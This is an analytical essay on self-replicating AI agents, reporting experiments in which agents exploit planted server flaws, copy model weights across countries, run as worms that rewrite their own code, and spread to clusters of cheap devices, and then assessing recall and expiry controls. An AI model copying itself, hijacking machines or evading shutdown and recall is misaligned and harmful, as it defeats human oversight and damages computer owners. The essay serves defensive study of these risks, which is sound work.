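| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

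Agents using the open-weight Qwen models had their own weights available to copy. Claude and GPT are not open-weight, so Air and colleagues had agents using those models copy Qwen3.5-122B instead.

The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore the rate at which one model installed another. The new agent would run on Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded only 19% of the time against the same target, so the high rate would last for only one generation. Opus's role in this experiment was like that of the factory that produces mosquitoes for release. Anthropic could stop further installations by Opus by closing the account, but this would not affect the copies of Qwen already running.

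Success rates rose quickly from one generation of models to the next. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes the commentator Casanova-Mazet, who considers this rise the new part of the study. According to the headline, experts think it is too soon to panic. The models in the table are no longer recent, and Anthropic was using Opus 4.8 in its own replication tests by October.

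Refusals also reduced the number of copies, most of all with Qwen3.5-122B, which refused 62% of the time. Air and colleagues don't consider refusals a dependable barrier, because they were inconsistent and anyone with a model's weights can train its safety behaviour away.

### Copies that make copies

A population sustains itself only if the copies can make more copies. To test this, Air and colleagues saved a successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B and set it to work on a new target with a different flaw, then did the same with one of the resulting copies. Excluding refusals, the success rate was 19% for the original, 9% at the second stage and 6% at the third. If each agent had only one attempt, the chance of getting through all three stages would be about one in a thousand, but a real agent could keep trying.

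The team also ran a chain without saved copies or any human help after the first instruction. Qwen3.6-27B started on a computer in Canada and copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The team ended the experiment while the last copy was still able to continue. This single run shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed.

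Suppose that each attempt lasts an hour and each success adds one agent. By Crawley and Tanaka's growth condition, a population with the lowest of these rates, 6%, grows if defenders remove fewer than 6% of the agents per hour, which means that copies survive for more than about 17 hours on average. Counting every refusal as an hour-long failure lowers the third-stage rate to 1.4% (6 of 421 runs) and raises the necessary survival time to about three days. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, so even the lower rate could sustain growth.

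That calculation assumes a ready supply of computers as easy to enter as the ones in the experiment. Air and colleagues told the agent where its target was. They expect the main bottleneck outside the laboratory to be finding servers that have suitable GPUs, are reachable from the internet and have a flaw the agent can use. If finding each target took two days, then at a 6% success rate copies would have to survive for about 34 days on average to keep the population from shrinking, and a ten-day detection time would probably make it shrink. Whether the weights of current models could sustain themselves depends heavily on how common suitable computers are, which the experiment did not measure.

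### Planted flaws and conspicuous traffic

The targets were easy, as Air and colleagues acknowledge. They built each one with a known type of flaw and none of the defences that a company would normally add, such as web application firewalls and intrusion detection software. Each application also stored login details for the underlying computer, which real applications rarely do, so an intruder would usually need further steps to obtain them.

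They reply that the four types of flaw they used are common in real software, and that AI systems are getting better at breaking into computers anyway. They present the study mainly as evidence about what happens after a break-in. That description is fair, so 19% and 81% are not estimates of the chance of success against an ordinary company's server.

The results support the narrower claim. With Qwen3.5-122B, the agent gained full control of the target in 64% of the runs where it did not refuse, but produced a working copy in only 19%. Most failures came after the break-in, when a second agent had to take over and move the model. Harder targets would reduce the 64%, while better software for coordinating the agents could reduce the later failures.

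Another objection is that copying weights is hard to hide. A 119-gigabyte transfer shows up in network records, and a GPU that suddenly runs at full capacity is also visible. Air and colleagues agree that defenders could in principle detect replication from such signals, but they say the agents moved the files in different ways and set up each copy differently, so there was no fixed pattern to search for. Large transfers are also routine where people work with AI models, and each replication took only 30 to 60 minutes.

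The point about routine transfers is stronger than it may seem, because computers that can run a large model tend to be in places where such transfers are normal. A company that keeps a list of its own models and servers should still be able to spot any it did not install. The comparison with the ten-day detection time is weaker, because ordinary intruders do not need to move a file that large to every computer they enter. An agent that copies only text files would not need to move one either, and its requests to a model supplier would look like any other application's.

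### A worm that shares its model

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested one that uses an open-weight model to work out how to enter each machine. They ran it 15 times, for seven days each time, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices. On average it took control of 23.1 machines (70%) and copied itself to 20.4 (62%). The copying continued for about five generations on average and seven at most.

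Most of those machines could not have run the model. On a machine with a GPU, the worm installed a copy of the weights. On a smaller machine, it installed only the agent's software, which sent its requests to a GPU machine that the worm had already taken over. The agents on smaller machines still needed a model, but they got it from another part of the same population, so no company could cut them off by closing an account.

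This arrangement also means that a recall would have to find every GPU machine the worm uses, including any outside the defenders' own network. In the experiment, the worm began by using GPU machines outside the test network, which stood for computers it had captured earlier. If defenders missed some, the other infected machines could send their requests to those. Guan and colleagues write that, for this reason, disabling any subset of the infected machines would not neutralise the worm. That claim is too broad, because disabling all the GPU machines would leave the rest unable to plan.

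The copies were not always identical either, because the agent several times rewrote its own code after a failed attempt. Guan and colleagues therefore placed all their containment measures outside the virtual machines, where the agent could not change them. Altered copies, like recruited agents, could escape a search for exact copies, and changes that help an agent spread could accumulate over generations.

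Older worms such as WannaCry, which spread around the world in 2017, carried a fixed set of attacks, so fixing the corresponding flaws was enough to stop them. Guan and colleagues' worm devised a separate attack for each machine. It sometimes used published security notices to exploit flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. Fixing one flaw would therefore block one route of attack but would not stop the population from spreading.

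Guan and colleagues planted the flaws, as Air and colleagues did. Every machine had at least one, and no software or staff tried to stop the worm. Guan and colleagues call this density of flaws artificial and say that the experiment did not test whether the worm could find scattered targets or avoid active monitoring. Even under these favourable conditions, the worm failed to copy itself to more than a third of the machines in a week. But they deliberately left out features that would have made it harder to detect or remove, and a criminal would have no reason to leave those out.

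### Running on television boxes

The need for GPUs limits where weights can go. If a model could run on cheap household devices, far more computers would be suitable and their owners would be much less likely to notice it. Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested how close this is for Anthropic and published their results on 12 October in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*.

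In the hardware test, a model with 9 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights) had to get a model running on unfamiliar machines, and it succeeded on 8 of 9 types. According to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese news report, the machines ranged from a small hobbyist board to a powerful desktop GPU, and the installed model was a different one with 8 billion parameters. This is useful evidence because ordinary malware often fails at this step, since it can't adapt to a device its author never considered.

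Zhou and Freeman also divided a 26-billion-parameter model among 15 Android television boxes that cost $55 each. No single box had enough memory for it, but together they ran it at 0.39 tokens per second. A token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, so the boxes would need nearly an hour to produce 1,000 words. The researchers divided the model themselves, so they tested the hardware but not self-replication.

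They estimate that a population on such devices might take days to double. The speed of the television boxes makes that plausible. If an agent had to generate 100,000 tokens to set up one copy, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would need about three days. Doubling every three days, a single copy would become about 131,000 in 51 days if nobody removed any and suitable devices never ran out.

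There may be enough devices for that. 量子位 describes Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, mostly cheap television boxes and routers, that numbered more than two million at its peak. At 15 devices per copy, two million could run about 133,000 copies of the model. The article puts their combined speed at 80,000 tokens per second, which it compares to the output of 40 high-end GPUs, but at 0.39 tokens per second per copy the total would be about 52,000. Either way, the population would be weak for its size. Its devices would also have thousands of owners, with no central computer to switch off.

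The third experiment tested replication itself on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete the full cycle. GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials, and 量子位 adds that it reached seven in the other. When agents passed notes about earlier problems to later generations, the installation success rate rose from 45% to as much as 84%. So a copy may benefit from earlier agents' experience through a text file even if its weights never change.

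The experiment had two important simplifications. Each imitation device had an open connection that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman describe the result as an upper bound on success in the real world. The devices were also too small to run GLM-5.2, which directed the copying from a separate server instead. The model it installed on them had 8 billion parameters and could not have directed the process itself. As with Claude Opus 4.6, the capable model stayed where it was and copied a weaker one, so switching off its server would have stopped the spread.

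Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that the researchers had set them up to work. The Dispute Index records similar criticism from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of *The Register*. Kurtzer is right about hacking, because the connection was open and there was nothing to break into. He is also right about self-replication in the strict sense, because GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. But "no agency" seems too strong for a system that configured the machines and corrected its own errors, even though the researchers chose its goal.

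Zhou and Freeman state both simplifications in their post, and they warn about what happens when the directing model becomes small enough to be copied from device to device. They found that models of up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that one will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026. Because the test uses imitation devices without logins, that model would still have to get into real devices and run on them fast enough to replace the copies that owners unplugged.

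### Replicators outside tests

As of 5 December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an AI model or agent spreading from computer to computer on its own outside a test. In October, the security firm Red Code noted in *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) that Anthropic had not demonstrated an autonomous worm in the wild. Personas are a separate case because people already spread them, and so are copies that a user requests, like Alice's.

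The lack of reports is better evidence against spreading agents that copy their weights than against ones that copy only their text files. Somebody would probably notice a population that moved a hundred gigabytes at a time and occupied expensive GPUs, although a slow one on television boxes could go unnoticed for longer. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that an agent that copied only its text files would be one more small web application that sends requests to a model. If it broke no laws and somebody's forgotten account kept paying the bills, nobody would have much reason to look for it.

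## Checking which mosquito lessons apply to AI agents

If someone found a spreading population of AI agents, evidence from mosquito releases would be a good guide only where the agents spread as mosquitoes do. The most obvious difference is that agents do not mate.

### Copying without mating

*Wolbachia* and the RIDL gene spread through a population one generation at a time, and only within the species. But an AI agent can copy its files at any moment, and the tenth copy can be identical to the first.

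Agents can also change without reproducing. An agent can rewrite its own instructions, take a paragraph from an unrelated agent's files, or keep its files and switch to another company's model. *Personality Self-Replicators* compares such agents to memes, which have no sharp boundaries between species and can split and combine freely. One commenter on the essay adds that agents might start and stop copies of themselves as needed and merge what the copies gained.

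"Descendant" is harder to define for AI agents than for mosquitoes. In Jacobina, DNA from the release strain turned up in larvae that lacked the lethal gene. Similarly, a useful passage from a recalled agent's files could survive in the files of an agent that nobody regards as a copy. Anyone who promised to remove every descendant would have to decide how much shared text makes an agent a descendant.

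AI agents don't mate, so cytoplasmic incompatibility doesn't apply to them. An agent loses nothing when the agents around it are of another kind, so it faces no invasion threshold of that sort. A single agent can found a population if it makes working copies faster than they disappear.

Diluting the population with harmless agents therefore fails too. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 agents on a network are harmful. Adding 3,750 harmless agents would reduce the harmful share to 20%, as it would with mosquitoes, but all 950 would still be running and copying themselves. The harmless agents would help only if they used up something the harmful ones needed. A commenter on the essay expects clumsy early replicators to do this by accident, by taking the easiest money from scams and leaving less for capable ones later. That is speculative, and a defender who tried it on purpose would have to recall the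 added agents as well.

Agents might have a different kind of threshold, one that depends on their number rather than their share of the population. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, a group of collaborating agents may grow where a smaller group would die out. Defenders could get below this threshold only by removing agents, but it would help a recall because the remaining agents would then dwindle without further removals. Nobody has measured such a threshold in real agents, so it would be unwise to rely on one.

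AI agents can also spread farther and faster than Wolbachia. The infection in Cairns took a year to advance one or two hundred metres, while the chain of copies that Air and colleagues ran passed through four countries in under three hours.

### Whether agents have heredity

Since agents have no genes, it is tempting to conclude that they have no heredity and cannot evolve. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection, and none of them mentions genes:

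1. Individuals in a population differ in form or behaviour.
2. Those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce.
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

Lewontin points out that natural selection can work through any mechanism of inheritance, including cultural transmission. Selection also doesn't require a shortage of anything. Two strains of bacteria in unlimited broth are under selection if one divides faster. Suppose one version of an agent doubles every two days and another every three days, and each starts with a single copy. After 30 days there are 32,768 copies of the first and 1,024 of the second, so the faster version makes up 97% of the total even if neither slowed the other's growth.

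Agent files can easily meet the first two conditions. The third is harder to meet because it requires success itself to be heritable. An agent that spreads because its owner forgot to close a well-funded account passes on no advantage unless its copies can use the account too. Selection can improve the files only if something in them helps agents spread.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, simulated selection among AI agents. In each of 25 rounds, they gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before any question. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, it paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer, so it needed to be right 80% of the time to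 break even. In the other, it paid one unit for every token it produced, so it broke even at 100 tokens per answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was a reworded copy of one used by the five most profitable agents. In a third, neutral condition, the program removed and copied agents at random. The team ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
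|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy seemed to rise in the neutral condition, which had no selection, although the rise was not statistically significant. The model that reworded the prompts may have tended to make them more careful, so some of the improvement in the first market could have come from the rewording. Final accuracy in that market was still significantly higher than in the neutral condition. In the second market, selection pushed the population the other way, towards prompts such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of that market's ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

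Nobody told the agents the payment rules or gave them feedback, so they could not have planned this. The second market also penalised only length, but accuracy collapsed too. A recall could have similar side effects if the agents that escaped it also differed from the rest in some other way.

The experiment contradicts the claim that agents have no heredity. If something copies agent files with variations and some versions last longer, the population adapts. But the researchers' program did all the removing and copying, so the result is not evidence that agents would do either on their own.

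### Exact copies and edited ones

Exact copying produces no variation, so it fails the first condition. Hintze (2026) therefore argues in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model that copies its own weights file replicates but cannot evolve. Selection tends to reduce the mutation rate because most mutations are harmful. Organisms cannot reduce it to zero, but some of the model populations in Hintze's experiments did.

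Hintze also bred tiny language models, each of which produced the text used to build and train the next. Of 60 offspring over three generations, 43 were exact copies. The other 17 contained errors, all of them fatal, because the text was nearly all computer code. Hintze then added passages that the computer ignores. A harmless misspelling appeared in one of them, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it. Hintze concludes that large, capable models are not heading toward this kind of reproduction for now, because training an offspring model takes too many resources and transfers only part of its parent's knowledge.

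Instructions in ordinary language seem to tolerate change much better than code does. Pilgrim and colleagues generated 1,751 reworded prompts, and every agent in every round still submitted an answer, though often a wrong one. This supports the view in *Personality Self-Replicators* that agents which copy only their text files can mutate freely and still work.

An agent that copies its weights exactly may still carry text files that change, such as the notes agents left for later generations in Zhou and Freeman's experiment. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) classes the inheritance of learned improvements as Lamarckian, after the old theory that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. A mosquito that survives a spraying cannot teach its young how to survive one. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, adds that AI systems could improve by design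 instead of waiting for a useful random mutation. AI agents could therefore adapt much faster than insects, although their speed also depends on how well they can judge which changes would help.

### Breeding and going feral

Heredity alone does not determine which traits selection would favour. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole models as individuals that reproduce when developers fine-tune them or train successors from them. At that level, people choose which models leave descendants.

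In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry compares this to breeding domestic animals. Companies and customers mostly select for obedient and helpful systems, and Boudry sees no reason why that should produce selfish ones. In this comparison, even a criminal who selects for harmful traits is a breeder. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) think breeding can go wrong too, since people can judge complex systems only by their behaviour and may miss rare failures. They accept that the self-copying seen so far is not a result of evolution, but warn that it allows a transition to evolution outside human control.

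Boudry agrees that blind selection would be dangerous among feral agents, meaning those that reproduce without human supervision. This agreement matters more for a recall than the dispute over how close we are to that situation, because a population that needs recalling is probably unsupervised.

*Personality Self-Replicators* argues that selection would act on a spreading population of AI agents. Each change to an agent's files, even a line added to its history, is a mutation. The agents that spread best leave the most copies, so over time the population should become better at surviving and more inclined to spread. The underlying model limits this process because selection among text files cannot alter the weights on a company's server. An agent's descendants therefore keep that model's abilities and its tendency to refuse some requests, at least until they switch to another model. A reader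 of Boudry's essay makes a similar point about feral dogs, which still behave in many ways like the animals people bred.

In replies to comments, the essayist is less certain and notes that many lineages die out. Survival would depend largely on how well agents hid from the companies that supply their models, and on whether the average altered copy did as well as its parent. Another commenter, who ran an OpenClaw agent for research tasks, thought it too passive to be much of a threat because it kept asking for permission. These doubts are reasonable for the agents of March 2026, but they concern how soon selection might begin, not whether it could. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to assess how readily a given agent system could evolve, which would be more useful than either side's intuition.

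### When a partial recall makes the next one harder

A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* compares a half-finished recall to a misused antibiotic. The commenter thinks reducing the number of agents but stopping before it reaches zero is about the worst thing defenders could do. Boudry quotes a similar warning from Müller and colleagues, who argue that any control that isn't completely effective selects for the ability to evade it.

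Suppose there are 10,000 agents and 1% of them have instructions that help them evade a particular block. The block stops 95% of ordinary agents but only 10% of the evaders. After each recall, the survivors multiply until there are 10,000 again, and both kinds multiply equally fast.

| Recall | Evaders beforehand | Agents left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 585 |
| Second | 15% | About 1,800 |
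| Third | 77% | About 7,000 |

The same block removes 94% of the population on the first attempt but only 30% on the third. Mosquito programmes face the same problem when insects evolve resistance to an insecticide.

The effect depends on evasion being heritable. If some agents survive only because nobody searched the computers they were on, their copies have no special protection, and a more thorough search will find them. The few missed households in the simulations by Sánchez and colleagues were like these unsearched computers. A recall team would need to know whether the survivors had a heritable way of evading it or had only been missed. It could check by comparing the survivors' files with those of the agents it had stopped.

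The commenter concludes that defenders should not use a measure unless they are reasonably sure it will stop every replicator in its niche. This goes too far, because even the first recall in the example prevents most of the harm until the population recovers, and it gives defenders time to prepare something else. The essayist accepts the warning only to the extent that the replicators are already evolving, and worries less about a handful that hardly change. A better lesson is to avoid repeating a measure that has left survivors. If evading one block does not help an agent evade another, using both at once should leave far fewer agents than using them one after the other.

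Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and security companies, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. This is somewhat reassuring about harm but offers little reassurance about recall, because Boudry also thinks feral AI systems would probably be very hard to stamp out completely.

### Traits that outlast the files

Deleting an agent's files and weights may not remove every trace of its behaviour, because other models may have trained on text it wrote. Researchers call it subliminal learning when a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output never mentions the trait.

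Vo, Nguyen and colleagues followed such a trait through ten generations in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). They trained a copy of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to favour owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After discarding every answer that contained words, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining numbers and repeated the process. When asked to choose an animal, the first owl-trained models always mentioned owls. The share of answers mentioning owls fell to 55.6% in the next generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The untreated model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

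The trait could also be present without showing in a model's answers. When the team removed the standard system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls in 180 answers. Measurements inside the models still showed a shift in the same direction as in the original owl-trained models. A team that tested only behaviour, and only in this setting, would have declared the trait gone.

The result covers three lines of descent, two of which the team chose because their first models produced plenty of usable numbers. Every generation also started from the same base model, which makes transfer much easier. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared transfer within and between small models. When both models were the same, 97% of the trained models showed a stronger preference than any control, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage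 points. When the models had different architectures, 14% did, with a median increase of 2.5 points.

Nief, Fu and colleagues are more sceptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). LoRA saves computation by training a small set of numbers added to a model and leaving its original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead, and mostly disappeared when the system prompt changed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when training all the weights of one small model, so "artifact" seems too strong, but the effect is clearly fragile. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that the effect reproduces reliably overall, but that one model, Ministral, did not show it at all.

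This is a minor worry for recalls at present. The models in these experiments trained on thousands of outputs from a single source, whereas an escaped agent's writing would usually be a tiny part of another model's training data. The experiments also passed on a liking for owls, which doesn't show that an ability to copy files would pass on the same way.

### Evasion and dependence

Mosquitoes adapt to a control programme only through selection over many generations, whereas an agent might respond within minutes. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents as problem solvers that will try to get around obstacles, and a commenter suggests they could predict threats and adapt in advance. An agent that read about a planned recall could move its files or stop its visible activity until the search was over.

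This argument is untested, because researchers have not yet observed how a spreading population of AI agents reacts to a recall. The worm that Guan and colleagues tested rewrote its code after failed attempts to enter a machine, but nobody was trying to remove it. Until there is direct evidence, it seems prudent to assume that some agents would react, and that a slow, public recall would work less well against agents than against mosquitoes.

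The other large difference, which favours the defenders, is that many agents depend on a company's model for every decision. A RIDL mosquito would be similar if it needed a continuous supply of tetracycline from the factory. If the company refuses an agent's requests, the agent stops working at its next request. No mosquito programme has had such a fast way to stop what it released, since even the RIDL gene takes months to disappear.

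These two differences affect each other, because agents that lose a supplier would naturally look for another. Agents with a second account or an open-weight model would survive the cut-off, and if their files explained how to arrange this, their copies could do the same. In March the essayist thought the few companies with sufficiently capable models could intervene very effectively, since open-weight models were poor at long tasks. By October an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, had completed the full cycle in Zhou and Freeman's test, so companies may not have this control for long.

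### The lessons that carry over

Leakage also applies to AI agents, and it can be worse for them. In the earlier example, each agent makes 50 copies and 3% of them escape the limit, which leaves an average of 1.5 successors. If these escape by chance, as most surviving RIDL larvae do, the limit still applies to their own copies, and the next generation has about 2.25 escapees. If they escape because of a change in their files, all of their copies inherit the change and escape too, and the next generation has 75.

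| Lesson from mosquitoes | Does it apply to agents? | Why, or with what change |
|---|---|---|
| A population can grow after releases stop | Yes | Copying has to outpace removal, whatever share of all agents the population makes up |
| High counts during releases are poor evidence of persistence | Yes | Copies that people keep launching can hide a population that would otherwise shrink |
| A small leak can defeat a built-in limit | Yes | An escape can pass to every later copy |
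| A survey can miss hidden remnants | Yes | A stored backup can outlast any mosquito egg |
| Treated places refill from untreated ones | Yes | Any computer the agents can reach counts as a neighbour |
| A population must pass a certain share before it spreads | No | Agents lose nothing by being rare, unless they need to collaborate |
| Adding harmless individuals can reverse an invasion | No | Harmful agents keep copying themselves regardless |
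| Slow local spread gives time to respond | No | Distance hardly slows a copy |
| The population cannot anticipate a recall | Not safely | Agents might, though nobody has tested it |

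## Choosing ways to stop agents and finding where they fail

A spreading AI agent needs a computer, a model, a network connection and usually some money. Different people and companies control these, so each can stop some agents but not others.

| Who acts | Agent that copies only text files, on a rented server | Agent with its own weights, on a rented server | Agent with its own weights, on a hijacked home or office machine |
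|---|---|---|---|
| **Hosting company** | Can switch it off | Can switch it off | Cannot reach it |
| **Model supplier** | Can cut it off, until it finds another model | Has nothing to cut off | Has nothing to cut off |
| **Payment service** | Can stop it once fees fall due | Can stop it once rent falls due | Has no payments to block |
| **Network operator** | Can stop it by separating it from its model | Can isolate it, but it keeps running | Can isolate it, but it keeps running |
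| **Device owner** | Same as the hosting company | Same as the hosting company | Can unplug or wipe the machine |

### What each of them can do

A hosting company can switch off a rented server without knowing what kind of agent is on it. According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, this should work well for an agent that is visible on the open web and uses an ordinary host. Finding the server is harder. The essay recommends that hosts look for servers that send frequent requests to model suppliers and watch those for dangerous behaviour. But many legitimate products send such requests too, and the essay acknowledges that telling acceptable agents from unacceptable ones may become very difficult. An agent that runs its own weights would send no such requests, so a host would have to look for unexplained GPU use instead.

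Some agents might not have a hosting company. The essay describes Moltbunker, a project that advertised encrypted hosting for agents across a network of machines with no central operator. The essayist suspects it was a cryptocurrency scam, but in March 2026 thought a working equivalent could plausibly appear within a year.

A model supplier can stop every copy that shares an account by closing that account. If each copy has its own account, the supplier has to recognise the agents by their requests. The essay suggests giving the model a standing instruction to detect such agents, although an agent could split its work into requests that each look harmless. One supplier's refusal also achieves little unless the others refuse too, because an agent that can use several companies' models needs only one of them to accept its requests.

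Cutting off an agent's payments stops it more slowly, because an agent that has prepaid a month's rent has a month to copy itself after its card stops working. Blocking a card is straightforward, but the essayist expects agents to use cryptocurrency more often. The essayist does not know how hard it would be to shut down a token completely, and thinks agents might move to new tokens faster than anyone could shut down the old ones.

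Internet providers, and companies that deliver web pages for other sites, could filter traffic for keywords that identify agents. Encryption limits this, because they can usually see where a message is going but not what it contains. Blocking works best against an agent that copies only text files, because it cannot plan without its model supplier. An agent with its own weights would keep running behind the block and could spread again once the block ended.

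Owners who notice that their devices have been hijacked can unplug them. Unplugging a small share of devices may stop many agents when each model runs on several devices. Zhou and Freeman used 15 television boxes to run a single model, so without spares, losing any one box would stop it. If a tenth of owners unplugged their boxes at random, only about 21% of the groups would still have all 15 (0.9¹⁵). But if the agents could regroup the remaining boxes, they could still run about 90% as many copies as before.

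A defender who found a security flaw in the agents' shared software might be able to disable many of them at once, regardless of who hosted them. People found many ways to attack OpenClaw soon after it became popular, but its developers were also fixing flaws quickly. Using such a flaw would also mean breaking into other people's computers, which requires legal authority in most countries.

### Why nobody can withdraw released weights

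A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer cut off the agents that use it, because a downloaded copy runs without contacting the developer. The developer can still take down the download page, change the licence and ask other sites to delete their copies. These steps make the model harder to obtain, but they don't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

Building in an expiry date would not help much either. A model's weights are only numbers, so the software that runs them would have to check the date. Anyone who has the weights can run them with software that skips the check. A government could ban the model, but that would mainly stop people who follow the law.

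Agent software has the same problem. By March 2026, other developers had made about 51,000 copies of OpenClaw's code repository, so its original developers could not withdraw it by deleting the original.

Unlike an established *Wolbachia* infection, a stored model file does nothing until a person or an agent runs it. Defenders can therefore act against the computers that run the model, even though they cannot remove every copy of the file.

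Open weights also make it harder to stop agents that copy only text files. Any company with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model and sell access to it, so defenders would need all such companies to refuse the agents' requests. An agent could also rent a GPU and run the model itself. *Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that shutdown will be simple in the easiest cases and very difficult for an agent that combines an open-source model with hosting like Moltbunker's.

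### When no one has authority over every copy

Somebody has to get hosts, suppliers and payment services to act at about the same time, even if each of them is able to act. Reid and colleagues argue in their August 2026 study that no party can enforce a shutdown across the open internet once a self-copying population is loose, because no authority covers all the organisations involved. A company might shut down every agent it knew about while others survived elsewhere, in what they call a "shadow population". Investigators could still trace the surviving agents' actions to the company, although nobody would be supervising those agents.

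The controls they suggest therefore have to be in place before the agents spread. A company can cap the number of agents, the resources they use and their total spending. It can also use a model that is not capable enough to replicate, although Reid and colleagues think finding that capability threshold is mainly a job for AI labs and safety researchers. Caps work only where the company's own systems enforce them, so a $100 limit on the company's account does not affect a copy that earns its own money.

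Reid and colleagues are right that nobody could order every organisation to act, but organisations might cooperate voluntarily. To do so, they would need to know who was responsible for which agents. Commercial platforms can issue identifiers to their own agents, but no comparable body does this for agents that people run on their own machines. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers found only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. If there were no others, each person had nearly 90 agents on average, and acting against account holders would be much quicker than acting against agents one by one.

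The removal of Emotet, a malicious program that criminals used to get into computers and install other malware, shows what voluntary cooperation can achieve. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that law enforcement agencies from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests in 2021, but that it was spreading again within a year. Police also used the seized servers to send infected computers an update that removed the program on 25 April 2021. Emotet returned that November through computers already infected with TrickBot, another criminal program.

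So Emotet's return was mainly a new release by people who still had the code, rather than a spread from the few computers that police had missed. A recall of AI agents could likewise succeed and still leave someone with the files to start again. Emotet's copies also took orders from servers that police could seize, a weakness that agents with their own weights would lack.

### Expiry by default

With RIDL, nobody has to find every mosquito, because larvae with the lethal gene normally die unless they get tetracycline. The nearest equivalent in software is a program that stops unless it keeps receiving a renewal signal. Some computer scientists call this apoptotic computing, after apoptosis, in which cells destroy themselves when they stop receiving signals to stay alive.

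A program that stops unless it receives a renewal signal is safer than one that runs until it receives an order to stop. A stop order has to reach every copy, including hidden or unknown ones, while a renewal signal only has to reach the copies somebody wants to keep. But a fault in the renewal system, or an attack on it, would stop useful agents too. A hospital that relied on such agents would need another way to do their work during an outage.

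Credentials that expire work in a similar way. Suppose an agent's access to a hosting account lasts an hour and the host has to renew it. If the agent copies itself along with its login details, the copy loses access within the hour unless the host renews it. Expiry won't stop the copy if it can get credentials elsewhere, or if it runs its own weights on a hijacked computer and needs no account.

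Expiry also depends on somebody checking the credential when the agent uses it. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then cuts the limit to $10,000 a few days into a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. They suggest that the agent check again before committing. For a recall, it would be better for the bank or the seller to check, because an agent that has escaped its owner's control could skip the step.

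For the same reason, a limit is more secure outside the agent's files than inside them. An agent that can edit its files can delete an expiry date stored in them. The worm that Guan and colleagues tested rewrote its own code, though for other purposes. An agent cannot edit a rule on a supplier's server, although it may be able to find another supplier.

Some older worms were programmed to stop spreading on set dates. Sobig.F, an email worm from August 2003, was programmed to stop on 10 September that year. Code Red, which attacked web servers in 2001, spread only from the 1st to the 19th of each month, according to the infected computer's clock. An infected server with the wrong date could therefore keep spreading the worm after the others had stopped, and any server still infected could start again the next month.

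### How much leakage an expiry limit can tolerate

Suppose a company releases one agent with an expiry date. The agent makes three copies, each of those makes three more, and so on for seven generations before the date arrives. That produces 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 + 729 + 2,187 = 3,279 copies. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the date when it is made, about 3.3 copies will lose it on average. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999³²⁷⁹, or about 96%.

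More than 3.3 agents will lack the limit, because a copy that has lost it makes copies that lack it too. A copy that loses it in the second generation has 363 descendants by the end of the seventh, and none of them will expire. Counting such descendants, an average of about 21 agents lack the limit, and the rest stop on schedule. If the youngest survivors and their descendants keep making three copies each, then within five more generations they will, on average, replace all the agents that expired.

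RIDL leaks much more than this, but its survivors still pass on a working lethal gene, so the gene disappears anyway.

A company could make the limit more reliable or make the agents expire sooner. To keep the chance of any escape over seven generations below 1%, the limit could fail in no more than about one copy in 326,000. If the agents expired after three generations instead, there would be 39 copies, and the chance of an escape would be about 4% even with the original failure rate. Making agents expire sooner and renewing them more often therefore seems more practical than building a limit that almost never fails.

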